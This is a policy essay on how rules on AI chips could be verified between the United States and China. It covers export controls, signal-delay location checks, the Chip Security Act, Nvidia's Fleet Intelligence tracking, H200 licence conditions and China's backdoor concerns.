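# Verifying rules on AI chips between the United States and China

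## Why checks on AI chips would have to cover both the United States and China

Arms control treaties usually include verification, which lets one party check whether another is keeping a rule without relying on its word. Researchers have spent some years working out how to verify rules on artificial intelligence, and most of their proposals start from hardware. The most powerful AI systems need very large numbers of specialised chips, so two governments that agreed to limit such systems could check compliance by accounting for the chips. The United States and China are the governments that matter most here. Each controls only part of the world's chip supply and distrusts the other's hardware.

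### What an accelerator is, and why governments can count it

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Each round of adjustment takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, and an accelerator does thousands of them at once. The American company Nvidia sells the best-known accelerators, including the H100 and H200. The Chinese company Huawei sells a series called Ascend.

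Engineers measure the total computation in a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A US rule of January 2025 would have required companies to get a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the number formats common in training. If a real training run gets 40 per cent of that speed, one chip would need about 8,000 years to reach 10^26 operations, 10,000 chips would need about ten months, and 100,000 chips about a month. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) accordingly defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for multiple months, and does not propose checks on smaller users.

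Software is harder to control than chips because a finished model is a file, which a thief can copy without removing the original. A chip is in one place at a time, and very few factories can make one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of plants that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20. Other stages of production are even more concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips.

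Chips are easier to track at the factory than after they leave it. From a distance, an accelerator looks like any other computer, and Scher and Thiergart calculate that a data centre with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They conclude that inspectors should track chips from manufacture onwards and treat the search for secret data centres as a supplement.

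### The US controls since October 2022

The United States already restricts who may have these chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives most of the chronology. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences for advanced accelerators and chipmaking equipment bound for China, which cut off Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then designed slower versions for Chinese buyers. The bureau restricted those in autumn 2023, and Nvidia designed another, the H20. On 2 December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory to the controls (CSIS, *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*). In January 2025 it issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration abandoned that May without enforcing it. The administration restricted the H20 in spring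 2025, then approved its sale in August in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to "approved customers" in China, with a 25 per cent fee for the US government (Fortune, 2025).

That decision is a poor guide to what crosses the border now. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned it into a rule on 15 January 2026, with case-by-case review and a list of conditions. But Beijing had already told companies not to use US technology, according to Dawn's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* quotes Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, as saying on 17 November 2026 that the company was no longer shipping licensed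 data-centre chips of the H200's generation to China.

All of this is US law on US exports. It gives Washington some knowledge of where American chips go, but it doesn't limit the far larger number that stay in the United States or let Beijing see what American companies do with them.

### The argument for two-sided checks

The case for something broader runs as follows.

1. A limit on AI development will hold a state back only if it holds that state's rival back too.
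2. Each state can inspect the companies on its own territory and cannot freely inspect those on its rival's.
3. US rules, and any checking features that US companies build into their chips, reach only US-designed chips.
4. A rule that covers both states therefore needs checks that both governments accept.

The case for covering both countries rests mainly on the claim about rivals, and whether that claim is true depends on what the agreement is for. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. In one of their examples, such restraint would also do little good. Suppose an AI system would make it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction if its developers failed to secure it. A state that held back alone would bear the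 full disadvantage of doing so, and terrorists could still use the other state's system. Baker and colleagues see the same worry in domestic politics, where legislators in both countries appear to have retreated from stricter proposals for fear of falling behind.

Whether checks have to cover both countries depends on the purpose of the rule. A government that wants AI companies to test products before selling them to its own citizens has reason to require this whatever its rival does. If the purpose is to keep American chips out of Chinese military projects, only American chips in Chinese hands need to be checked. Checks could also fall mainly on the United States. In a hypothetical future described by Scher and Thiergart, the United States holds about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips and a US company builds a system that can do almost all remote work. China, afraid of what comes next,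 threatens war. The two governments agree that China will verify that American development is moving slowly, and most of the monitoring falls on the United States because China has few chips. Checks on both sides are therefore needed when a rule limits or sets conditions on the most powerful AI development wherever it happens, and both states have enough chips to break that rule.

Each state can generally inspect only within its own territory. The US government can compel answers from companies in California, but it needs permission to inspect in China. The Congressional Research Service notes that the bureau has had trouble inspecting even licensed end users there, who received their goods under American conditions. Intelligence agencies can provide some of the missing information. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence among their six possible layers of verification and think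 it may be feasible without the other side's consent. Satellites can also photograph a large data centre without permission, but the photographs don't show what the chips inside are computing, and evidence from spies is hard to show to anyone else.

A location check built into every accelerator Nvidia sold would give no information about Huawei's chips. US law, however, does cover Chinese-designed accelerators on paper. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims jurisdiction over some goods made entirely abroad if the maker used US technology, software or equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended this rule to chips produced for Huawei in 2020, and in May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips would violate US export controls. In practice, the law lets the United States punish companies within its reach. It does not show how many Ascend chips are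 in a Chinese data centre, and it did not stop Huawei from using other design firms as intermediaries to have Ascend chips made at TSMC.

Both governments would have to accept the checks, partly because the host, the state whose chips are under inspection, decides who enters its buildings and what equipment they may attach. The other reason is suspicion of the supplier. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of any check that runs on the chip itself, and Scher and Thiergart write that each party would need confidence that nobody had planted a backdoor, a hidden function that lets an outsider observe, control or disable the device. In July 2025, for example, China's cyberspace regulator raised security concerns about the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for Chinese buyers. A reading from an American feature inside an American chip may satisfy an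 American inspector, but Beijing could suspect that the feature is itself a backdoor.

### Whether the United States could manage alone

A serious alternative is for the United States to act without any agreement with China. Strong export controls would keep Chinese developers short of accelerators, and very strong security would keep them from skipping the training by stealing the weights of a finished American model. With no frontier development elsewhere, the US government could regulate its own companies, and slow them down if it saw reason to, without fear that a rival would overtake them. Scher and Thiergart, whose report is otherwise about how to verify agreements, concede near the start that this could work "at least in the short term".

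The distribution of chips gives the idea some support. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites data from the research group Epoch AI that attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, or under 6 per cent. The owners of many others are unknown, so China's true share could be higher, but the gap is large. The controls on manufacturing tools also look effective. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* finds that they appear to have a significant impact on China's semiconductor industry, and that the Dutch block on ASML's EUV machines should in principle prevent China from making chips at the two- and three-nanometre nodes, the most advanced generations of chip manufacturing.

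Both halves of the plan are hard to carry out, though. A company can use chips without owning them. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that capacity rented abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule against large rentals of this kind, which also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule (Barik, *Why US is tightening AI chip restrictions amid the Nvidia-China controversy*). The rental rule came four years after the first controls. The plan also assumes that several administrations in a row will keep export controls strong, but a single administration restricted the H20, then allowed its sale for a share of the revenue, and then offered a better chip.

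A single theft of model weights could undo much of what the chip controls had achieved, so the weights have to be secured against unusually well-resourced attackers. The top class of attacker that Scher and Thiergart consider can put the equivalent of 1,000 people on one operation for years, with a budget of up to a billion dollars. They also point out that capable AI systems might make operations on that scale far more common.

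The usual reply to the unilateral plan is that export controls give the United States leverage over China only as long as China depends on American chips or on chips made with American technology. Chinese policy aims to end that dependence. The Congressional Research Service dates the national plan for a world-leading semiconductor industry to 2014, eight years before the accelerator controls, and reports the argument that the controls encourage Chinese substitutes. By 21 August 2026, Chinese-made chips were cornering the Chinese market, according to the headline of *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

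That evidence is weaker than it sounds. Chinese suppliers can take most of the Chinese market because two governments have kept the foreign competitor out, and they can do so while supplying only a small share of the world's compute. But the reply is right about the direction of change. Each Ascend chip that replaces an Nvidia chip is one that Washington can neither withhold nor equip with a checking feature. Progress in algorithms adds to the problem by lowering the amount of compute that a dangerous system needs, so a lead in chips provides less safety. Selling more American chips to China might keep it dependent on them for longer, but would also give it the compute that the plan is supposed to withhold.

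The unilateral plan has another problem, which the story about the threat of war illustrates. Under the plan, China would have to watch the United States build systems of great military value and trust Washington to be careful with them. A secure American lead would remove the United States' need for verification but increase China's.

Relying on a lead could still work for the next few years, though no one knows how long. But Scher and Thiergart judge that most verification methods need years of research before they can be used, and in late 2024 they put secure on-chip mechanisms at least two years away. A government that began this research only after losing its lead would have nothing to offer in a negotiation except physical inspection, the most intrusive method.

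### Three jobs for a checking regime

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. An agreement between the two governments would set a compute threshold above which a violation becomes possible, and every collection of accelerators above that threshold would have to be in a monitored facility. They divide the work of achieving and maintaining this into three jobs.

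One task is to control new chips. Inspectors would follow each accelerator from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored facility, and the parties would normally refuse to transfer chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone outside the regime. Any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible today because the supply chain is so concentrated. But the companies they point to are TSMC, ASML and the three memory makers, none of which is Chinese-owned. Huawei reportedly also has Ascend chips made at factories inside China, and the Chinese company Changxin Memory Technologies is leading an effort to make high-bandwidth memory there. A tracking system built around the chokepoints of the American-led supply chain would miss this production unless China opened its factories to inspectors.

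Another job is to find hidden chips. Each state would declare the accelerators it already had when it joined, and the search would be for any it had left out. A regime that failed at this would monitor only the chips each state chose to show. If new chips were tracked perfectly, the search would matter only at the beginning, because no chips could be diverted to secret facilities later. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect this to be the first of the three jobs to fail. They measure facilities in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same total performance. Satellites can reliably pick out an undisguised facility of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws some 10 megawatts, but smaller ones blend in with ordinary buildings. If a state is actively concealing its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.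 By the arithmetic above, a facility at the upper end of that range could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a month.

The remaining job is to stop monitored chips from being misused. The many proposals for this include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, meters on the power supply and the network, security functions on the chip, and repeat runs of declared work to check that the results match. If doubt remains, the operator would cut the power. Because inspectors monitor every chip individually, a lower threshold makes this job more expensive but not impossible. Much of the equipment is still immature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of chip-based methods, calls them "technically feasible in principle but unevenly mature in practice".

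Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility. They do not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty obstacles, which they say may limit verification before the technical constraints do, and they do not examine how the United States and China would each verify that the other was enforcing the rules at home. Between these two countries, the questions they leave out are most of the problem. A rule halting production at untracked factories is easy to write, but it would require China to shut plants that it is relying on to escape American controls. Cameras are easy to buy, but the data centre being monitored may serve a military customer or hold a company's most valuable model. Even if engineers from both countries designed an inspection device together, either side might need an export licence before it could share the plans with the other.

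## How the United States tries to track its chips abroad

The United States has already begun tracking some chips by itself, for a narrower purpose than a treaty would have. It wants to know whether the accelerators that American companies sell abroad stay with approved buyers or end up in China without a licence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that some do end up there. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying this happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer".

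Other companies build Nvidia's processors into computers, which then go to cloud providers and data centres, often in a third country. By then Nvidia may have no contract with whoever holds the chips, and it has little recourse if a customer refuses an inspection. Huang told the senators that Nvidia had put Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, on a no-sale list after Megaspeed blocked some inspections of shipments. Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating. A check that ran on the chip itself would not require the customer to let inspectors in.

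### Measuring distance by signal delay

The best-known check of this kind is location verification by signal delay, also called ping-based location verification. It relies on the time a signal takes to travel. The chip holds a secret signing key, and the inspector holds a matching public key that can confirm a signature but not produce one. The check has four steps.

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
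2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature. A valid one shows that the reply came from this particular chip, and the fresh number shows that nobody prepared the reply in advance.
4. The server notes how long the round trip took and calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

The signal travels the distance twice, out and back, so the formula is:

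distance ≤ (signal speed × round-trip time) ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip 8 milliseconds after sending a request, the signal has travelled at most 1,600 km there and back, so the chip is at most 800 km away. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip must be outside it. Some links are faster than glass fibre, so a cautious inspector might instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. That raises the limit to 1,200 km, which still rules out mainland China.

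The result is a maximum distance, and the chip may be much closer. Delays are longer when cables don't run straight, network equipment holds data in queues, and the chip takes time to compute its signature. A reply after 8 milliseconds could come from a chip 700 km away or from one in the next street with a slow connection. The 800 km circle also includes the Malaysian peninsula and much of Sumatra, so an official can't tell from the reading which country the chip is in.

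A slow reply narrows down a chip's location much less than a fast one. If the reply takes 60 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 km of the server, an area that includes Singapore and most of China, so the delay isn't evidence that the chip is in China. A missing reply isn't evidence of that either, since the operator may have switched the chip off for repairs. The method can show that a chip is outside China, but the inspector would need a server close to the chip to show that it is inside.

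Signal delay is even less reliable for telling apart neighbouring cities on either side of a border. The centres of Hong Kong and Shenzhen are about 30 km apart, which adds 0.3 milliseconds to a round trip, and ordinary variation in network traffic can be larger than that. According to Financial Express, H200s bound for the mainland have waited in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter. With so small a difference in delay, the measurements could hardly show when those chips crossed the border. More servers would help, because each delay limits the chip to a circle around one server and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap, but uncertainty in the delays makes the edge of every circle imprecise.

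The method also assumes that the secret key has stayed in the chip, that the chip is running the software it should be, and that the server is where the inspector thinks it is. If any of these is false, the reading can't be trusted. Even a perfect reading gives only a distance and doesn't show who is using the chip or for what.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

US law does not yet require any such check, but the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). On 28 June, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, proposed adding another version to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

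The June text would require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre accelerators that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism is meant to show whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", which is any country under a US arms embargo, including China, or any other country that the Secretary of Commerce names. The Act does not cover ordinary central processors, network switches or chips for home computers.

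The mechanism can be separate from the chip, such as a periodic audit or inventory at the end user's approved site. It could also be a periodic declaration that all the chips are accounted for, made by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another body that the secretary considers reliable. An American company that used such declarations would have to keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The Act calls this declaration an attestation, a term that in computer security means a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity, its software or the work it has done. Another option is the signal-delay method, which uses a "trusted landmark server" and secure software or firmware on the chip's side. The secretary could also accept any other mechanism that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip. The original Senate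 bill, which the U.S. Congress published in 2025, contained only a one-line definition and none of these examples.

The secretary chooses among these methods after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and may set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, an American cloud company in Norway might only have to sign a declaration, while a new company in Malaysia might have to use chips that answer signals from a server.

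The choice matters because the options differ so much in strength. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, as some nuclear inspections are, so an operator who knows the date can prepare. The objection is sound, though nothing in the Act's text stops Commerce from requiring surprise visits in its rule.

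Once the Act became law, the secretary would have 210 days to report to Congress on possible mechanisms, 270 days to propose regulations, and a year to issue the final rule and impose the requirement. If the president signed in late December 2026, those dates would fall in July, September and December 2027. The first requirement could use only techniques that were feasible on the day of signing, and only as far as Commerce's recommendations to Congress supported it. A study of stronger mechanisms would be due within two years of signing, and the secretary could take two more years to require them, so with the same signing date they might not take effect until the end of 2030. Rehman notes that the May 2025 bill allowed only 180 days for the first requirement.

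In the March text that Rehman quotes, the final rule "includes" a requirement to inform the Bureau of Industry and Security whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not reached prohibited users. The June text changes this to "may include", so if that wording survives, the Commerce Department will decide whether to impose the requirement. News reports nonetheless describe it as firm. Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen wrote for Reuters in late November that chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

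The rule for when a company must report a chip suits the signal-delay method well. After a reasonable time for repairs, the company would have to report any chip whose mechanism could no longer confirm that it was somewhere permitted, even without evidence of smuggling. It would also have to report evidence of tampering. Slow or missing replies prove nothing by themselves, but they would give an official a reason to ask questions. Without a duty to report, the company could simply not tell officials about them.

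Commerce would also be allowed, but again not required, to keep a record of every exported chip, including its location and current user. Rehman wants the record to be mandatory because it could later help verify a treaty. It would be a useful start on a declaration of American chips abroad but would leave out the far larger number at home, because the June text exempts chips in the United States.

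The secretary could waive any of these requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress, after finding that the mechanisms put too great a burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security. The secretary would also have to show that existing export-control powers had not dealt with the large numbers of foreign chips that lack such mechanisms. That will become easier to argue as Huawei produces more chips.

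### Kill switches

Opponents of the Act fear that a tracking feature could create security risks. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that hackers who found a flaw in the mechanism could learn where sensitive American chips are, since the same products are sold at home and abroad, or could even disable them. The June text partly addresses this objection because it does not direct the secretary to require physical hardware changes for location checks, and a software mechanism could be limited to exported chips.

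*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, spyware and kill switches, which let someone turn a device off remotely. The provision is weaker than a ban. Nothing in the Act may be read as directing the secretary to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing stops a device from working outside a set area). The secretary may still be free to require them under another law, and a separate provision preserves the secretary's other enforcement powers. The original Senate bill, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, would have made two departments study methods to "modify the functionality" of covered chips. The June text omits that study, but a suspicious foreign buyer would remember it.

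### Whether tracking is feasible

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor, said in a November interview that Nvidia representatives who discussed the technical questions with him had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview, which he gave to MIT Technology Review.

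His account is second-hand, from a supporter of the bill, and he said that Nvidia never put the point in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. The two statements could both be true, since the association speaks for many chip companies and Nvidia is better placed than most to write the software. "This" could also mean several things, because the Act accepts both an in-person inspection and a signed reply to a server. Still, if the largest seller of accelerators privately thought the measures were feasible, the association's objection is much weaker.

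Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's public testimony, the company announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The stated aim was to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia had introduced the tool in December 2025 for customers to monitor their own equipment.

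TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes how Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence works. The operator installs an open-source program on its servers that reads data about the accelerators without changing them and sends the data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. On Nvidia's two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the system also includes attestation, the strongest part of the check, which verifies the hardware's identity and confirms that nobody has altered its configuration. The system supports the older Hopper generation without attestation, and this includes the H200, the most powerful accelerator that Washington has licensed for China.

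EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence establishes location by combining data from the server with communication delays, which would make it related to the method above. TecnoAndroid, however, reports that Nvidia has not specified how it will verify location during government audits or when the new requirement takes effect. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed penalties for customers who fail to comply. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites in person after delivery.

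The software covers more than 100,000 accelerators so far, about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Many of those chips are in the United States, where the new requirement does not apply. The share of exported chips is therefore higher, but Nvidia has not published that figure. The smugglers' customers are also the people least likely to install the software. If Nvidia compared its sales records with the chips that report in, missing installations could help investigators, but nobody outside the company can yet tell how complete the comparison would be.

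### The two bills in early December 2026

The Chip Security Act was being added to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking tools. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that on 3 December the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, gave the three measures the last approval they needed, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Her unnamed sources said that negotiators had barely changed the bills and might release the final package within days. As of 4 December, the package was unpublished and neither chamber had voted on it.

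The AI Overwatch Act deals with sales to China itself. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes the bill as introduced. The Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports, and Congress could stop a licence by enacting a joint resolution. A joint resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, so the power would rarely block a sale the president wanted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced that version by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026.

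The negotiators' version is stricter, but accounts of it differ. Eastland describes a block of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern, plus limits on renting such chips from abroad. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. The H200, one generation older than Blackwell, might remain available under licence in either case.

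Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for half a century, so this one is likely to pass too. President Trump has also said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips. But he pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang in November, and Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks* reported on 4 December that the chip measures could lead to a showdown between Congress and the president. If the measures fail, they are likely to return in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

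### Conditions for selling the H200 to China

For the H200, Washington has relied on licence conditions. The January 2026 rule, which ended a presumption that Commerce would refuse, also covers similar processors such as the MI325X from the American company AMD. Financial Express lists the conditions:

- The exports must not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau must not exceed 50 per cent of the quantity shipped to American customers for use in the United States.
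- Chinese buyers must follow export compliance procedures, including screening.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips' performance and security.
- Chips that enter the United States on the way to China are subject to a 25 per cent tariff.

The volume limit lets companies ship to China up to half as many eligible chips as they sell to American customers for domestic use. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee's chairman released in November. To ship all of them within the limit, the two makers would have needed to sell about 1.76 million chips to American customers. None of the approved chips had shipped by that date.

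US officials can check the limit from American companies' sales records. The tariff and the testing are also easy to check, because the makers assemble the chips in Taiwan and the administration requires the chips to pass through the United States on the way to China so that customs can collect the tariff. An official there could in principle count every chip and note its serial number. Beijing, already worried about backdoors, would find it hard to accept that the chips spend time in an American laboratory for a security test before they reach a Chinese data centre.

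The condition on buyers is the only one US officials can't check from the United States, because it depends on facts in China, such as whether a Chinese company screens its customers or is the company it claims to be.

### Who the approved buyers are

New York Times reporters visited the listed address of New Matrix, one company Commerce had cleared, and found an unfinished office in a Beijing industrial park with wires hanging from the ceiling. Their investigation, reprinted by The Business Times as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), found that the building's directory did not include the company and that staff at the nearby property management agency had no record of it. Before this autumn, New Matrix's registered address was a compound that thousands of other firms also use on paper. Its website named no employees.

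New Matrix had clearance to assemble H200s into servers for other companies. Corporate records connect two of its main owners with Wise Road, a Chinese private equity firm. The Commerce Department put Wise Road on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2024 for helping the Chinese government acquire companies with sensitive chip technology. Two analysts who examined the records thought New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road, but the investigation does not establish that it is.

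In a similar case in September, the listed address of Maginfra, another newly created assembler, was a small locked room with a few chairs and empty desks. Workers on the same floor had never seen anyone use it. Analysts believed Maginfra was an offshoot of the server maker Inspur, which is on the Entity List for working with the Chinese military. The two companies share personnel and patents.

The licensed buyers the reporters examined had less direct connections. Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology operates partly from a data centre belonging to Range, a cloud company that has sold services to military contractors, and several Yindun executives are related to Range's founder. Shanghai Jiatang grew out of Datang Telecom, a state-owned chipmaker that supplies the military. Maginfra, Yindun and Jiatang did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

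None of this is evidence that a licensed chip reached a Chinese military project. Many large Chinese technology companies have some connection with the state, so a rule that excluded all of them would leave few buyers, and Commerce may have known about these links and judged the risk acceptable. The empty offices are harder to excuse, because assemblers link the chipmaker to the final user, and an inspector tracing a shipment through New Matrix would have found nobody to ask. The reporters discovered this by visiting the address. Lau and colleagues put the number of approved buyers and assemblers at about two dozen, few enough for someone to have visited them all before Commerce issued the licences.

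### What an American official could learn, and why Beijing could not rely on it

If the Chip Security Act passes, and Commerce chooses signal checks for most buyers in South-East Asia and keeps the optional record, an official could look up an accelerator in Malaysia and find its serial number, its current user, and the time and distance limit of its last valid reply. If the replies stopped, the official could question the company or send an inspector. That would be much better than relying on a customer three sales down the supply chain.

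Many chips would still be missing from the record, because the requirement applies only when a company exports a chip or passes it on. A chip that was already abroad and stayed where it was would not need a mechanism. The official also could not tell from a chip's location which company was renting it over the network, the practice that the November 2026 rental rule addresses.

The location check would add almost nothing for an H200 that went to China legally. Officials already know the chip is in China and need to know whether the approved buyer still has it. The check relies on signal delay, which cannot distinguish between two buildings in the same city. An audit could show whether the buyer still has the chip, but the bureau has had trouble inspecting even licensed users in China.

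A Chinese official would learn even less from this system. Most American accelerators are in the United States and would not be required to respond to any server. Records on exported chips would go to the Commerce Department, with no provision for sharing them with the governments of the countries where the chips are. If Washington shared a list, Beijing would have to trust that it was complete.

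Extending the Act to American data centres would not fix this. A server under Chinese control could use the delay in a reply to estimate the distance to an American chip in Texas as well as an American server could. But an American company would have installed the key that signs the reply and could update the software that sends it, so Beijing could not rule out a forgery. Besides, under an agreement to limit AI development, Beijing would want to know how many accelerators American companies have and what they are computing, rather than where they are, which it does not doubt.

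## How China discourages purchases of US accelerators

In July 2025, long before any of the American proposals to track chips became law, a Chinese regulator cited them when it questioned Nvidia about the H20, a slower accelerator that the company had designed for Chinese buyers. Over the next sixteen months, officials limited Chinese purchases of one Nvidia product after another. They summoned the company, gave buyers informal guidance (unpublished instructions that have effect without a formal rule), checked cargo at ports, put conditions on state-funded data centres, drew up procurement lists and approved imports case by case. Only the summons and one of the procurement lists rest on public official acts. Most of what is known about the other measures comes from journalists' anonymous sources.

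### The summons of July 2025

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet and data regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement. China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) carries a same-day report from Xinhua, the state news agency.

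The regulator was suspicious because American lawmakers had called for tracking and location functions in exported chips, and because unnamed American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Neither reason shows that the H20 contains such a function. Nvidia could have the technology and leave it out of the H20, and the lawmakers' bill, the Chip Security Act, had not become law. The regulator offered no technical finding of its own.

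Still, American policy gave Beijing some reason to ask. The White House's AI Action Plan, published the week before the summons, told agencies to explore "new and existing location verification features" for keeping chips out of countries of concern. The word "existing" was awkward for Nvidia because it implied that chips already on sale had such features. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security, its main intelligence agency, had warned on WeChat that foreign-made chips might contain backdoors that would let the manufacturer collect data or switch on a microphone. The ministry suggested that people in key confidential posts use domestic chips and operating systems.

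Nvidia denied the allegation that evening, saying that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control. In August it published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that chips should not have such features because a hard-wired kill switch is a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. Its example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip. Nvidia accepted functions like "find my phone" if they are optional software that the user controls.

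That distinction has since become harder to apply. Customers can read the code of Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, but the requirement announced in November 2026 will make installing it mandatory for cloud companies abroad.

Neither a denial nor the documents the regulator requested could settle the dispute, since a designer who had hidden a function in a chip would leave it out of the paperwork. The summons was more useful as a threat. Under Chinese law a summons is usually not a penalty, and Geopolitechs puts the largest fine that Nvidia risked at 500,000 yuan, then about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious. The regulator began reviewing the American memory maker Micron on 31 March 2023, and Micron failed the review on 21 May. Some operators of critical infrastructure, mainly government agencies and state-owned companies, then had to remove Micron's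 chips, and private companies became wary of buying them too. The H20 summons did not open a review, but Chinese buyers could see that one might follow.

### Guidance to companies and checks at ports

By 12 August 2025, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging use of the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), which cites unnamed sources. The notices most strongly discouraged using the chip for government or national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. They went out over several weeks, so some may have preceded the summons.

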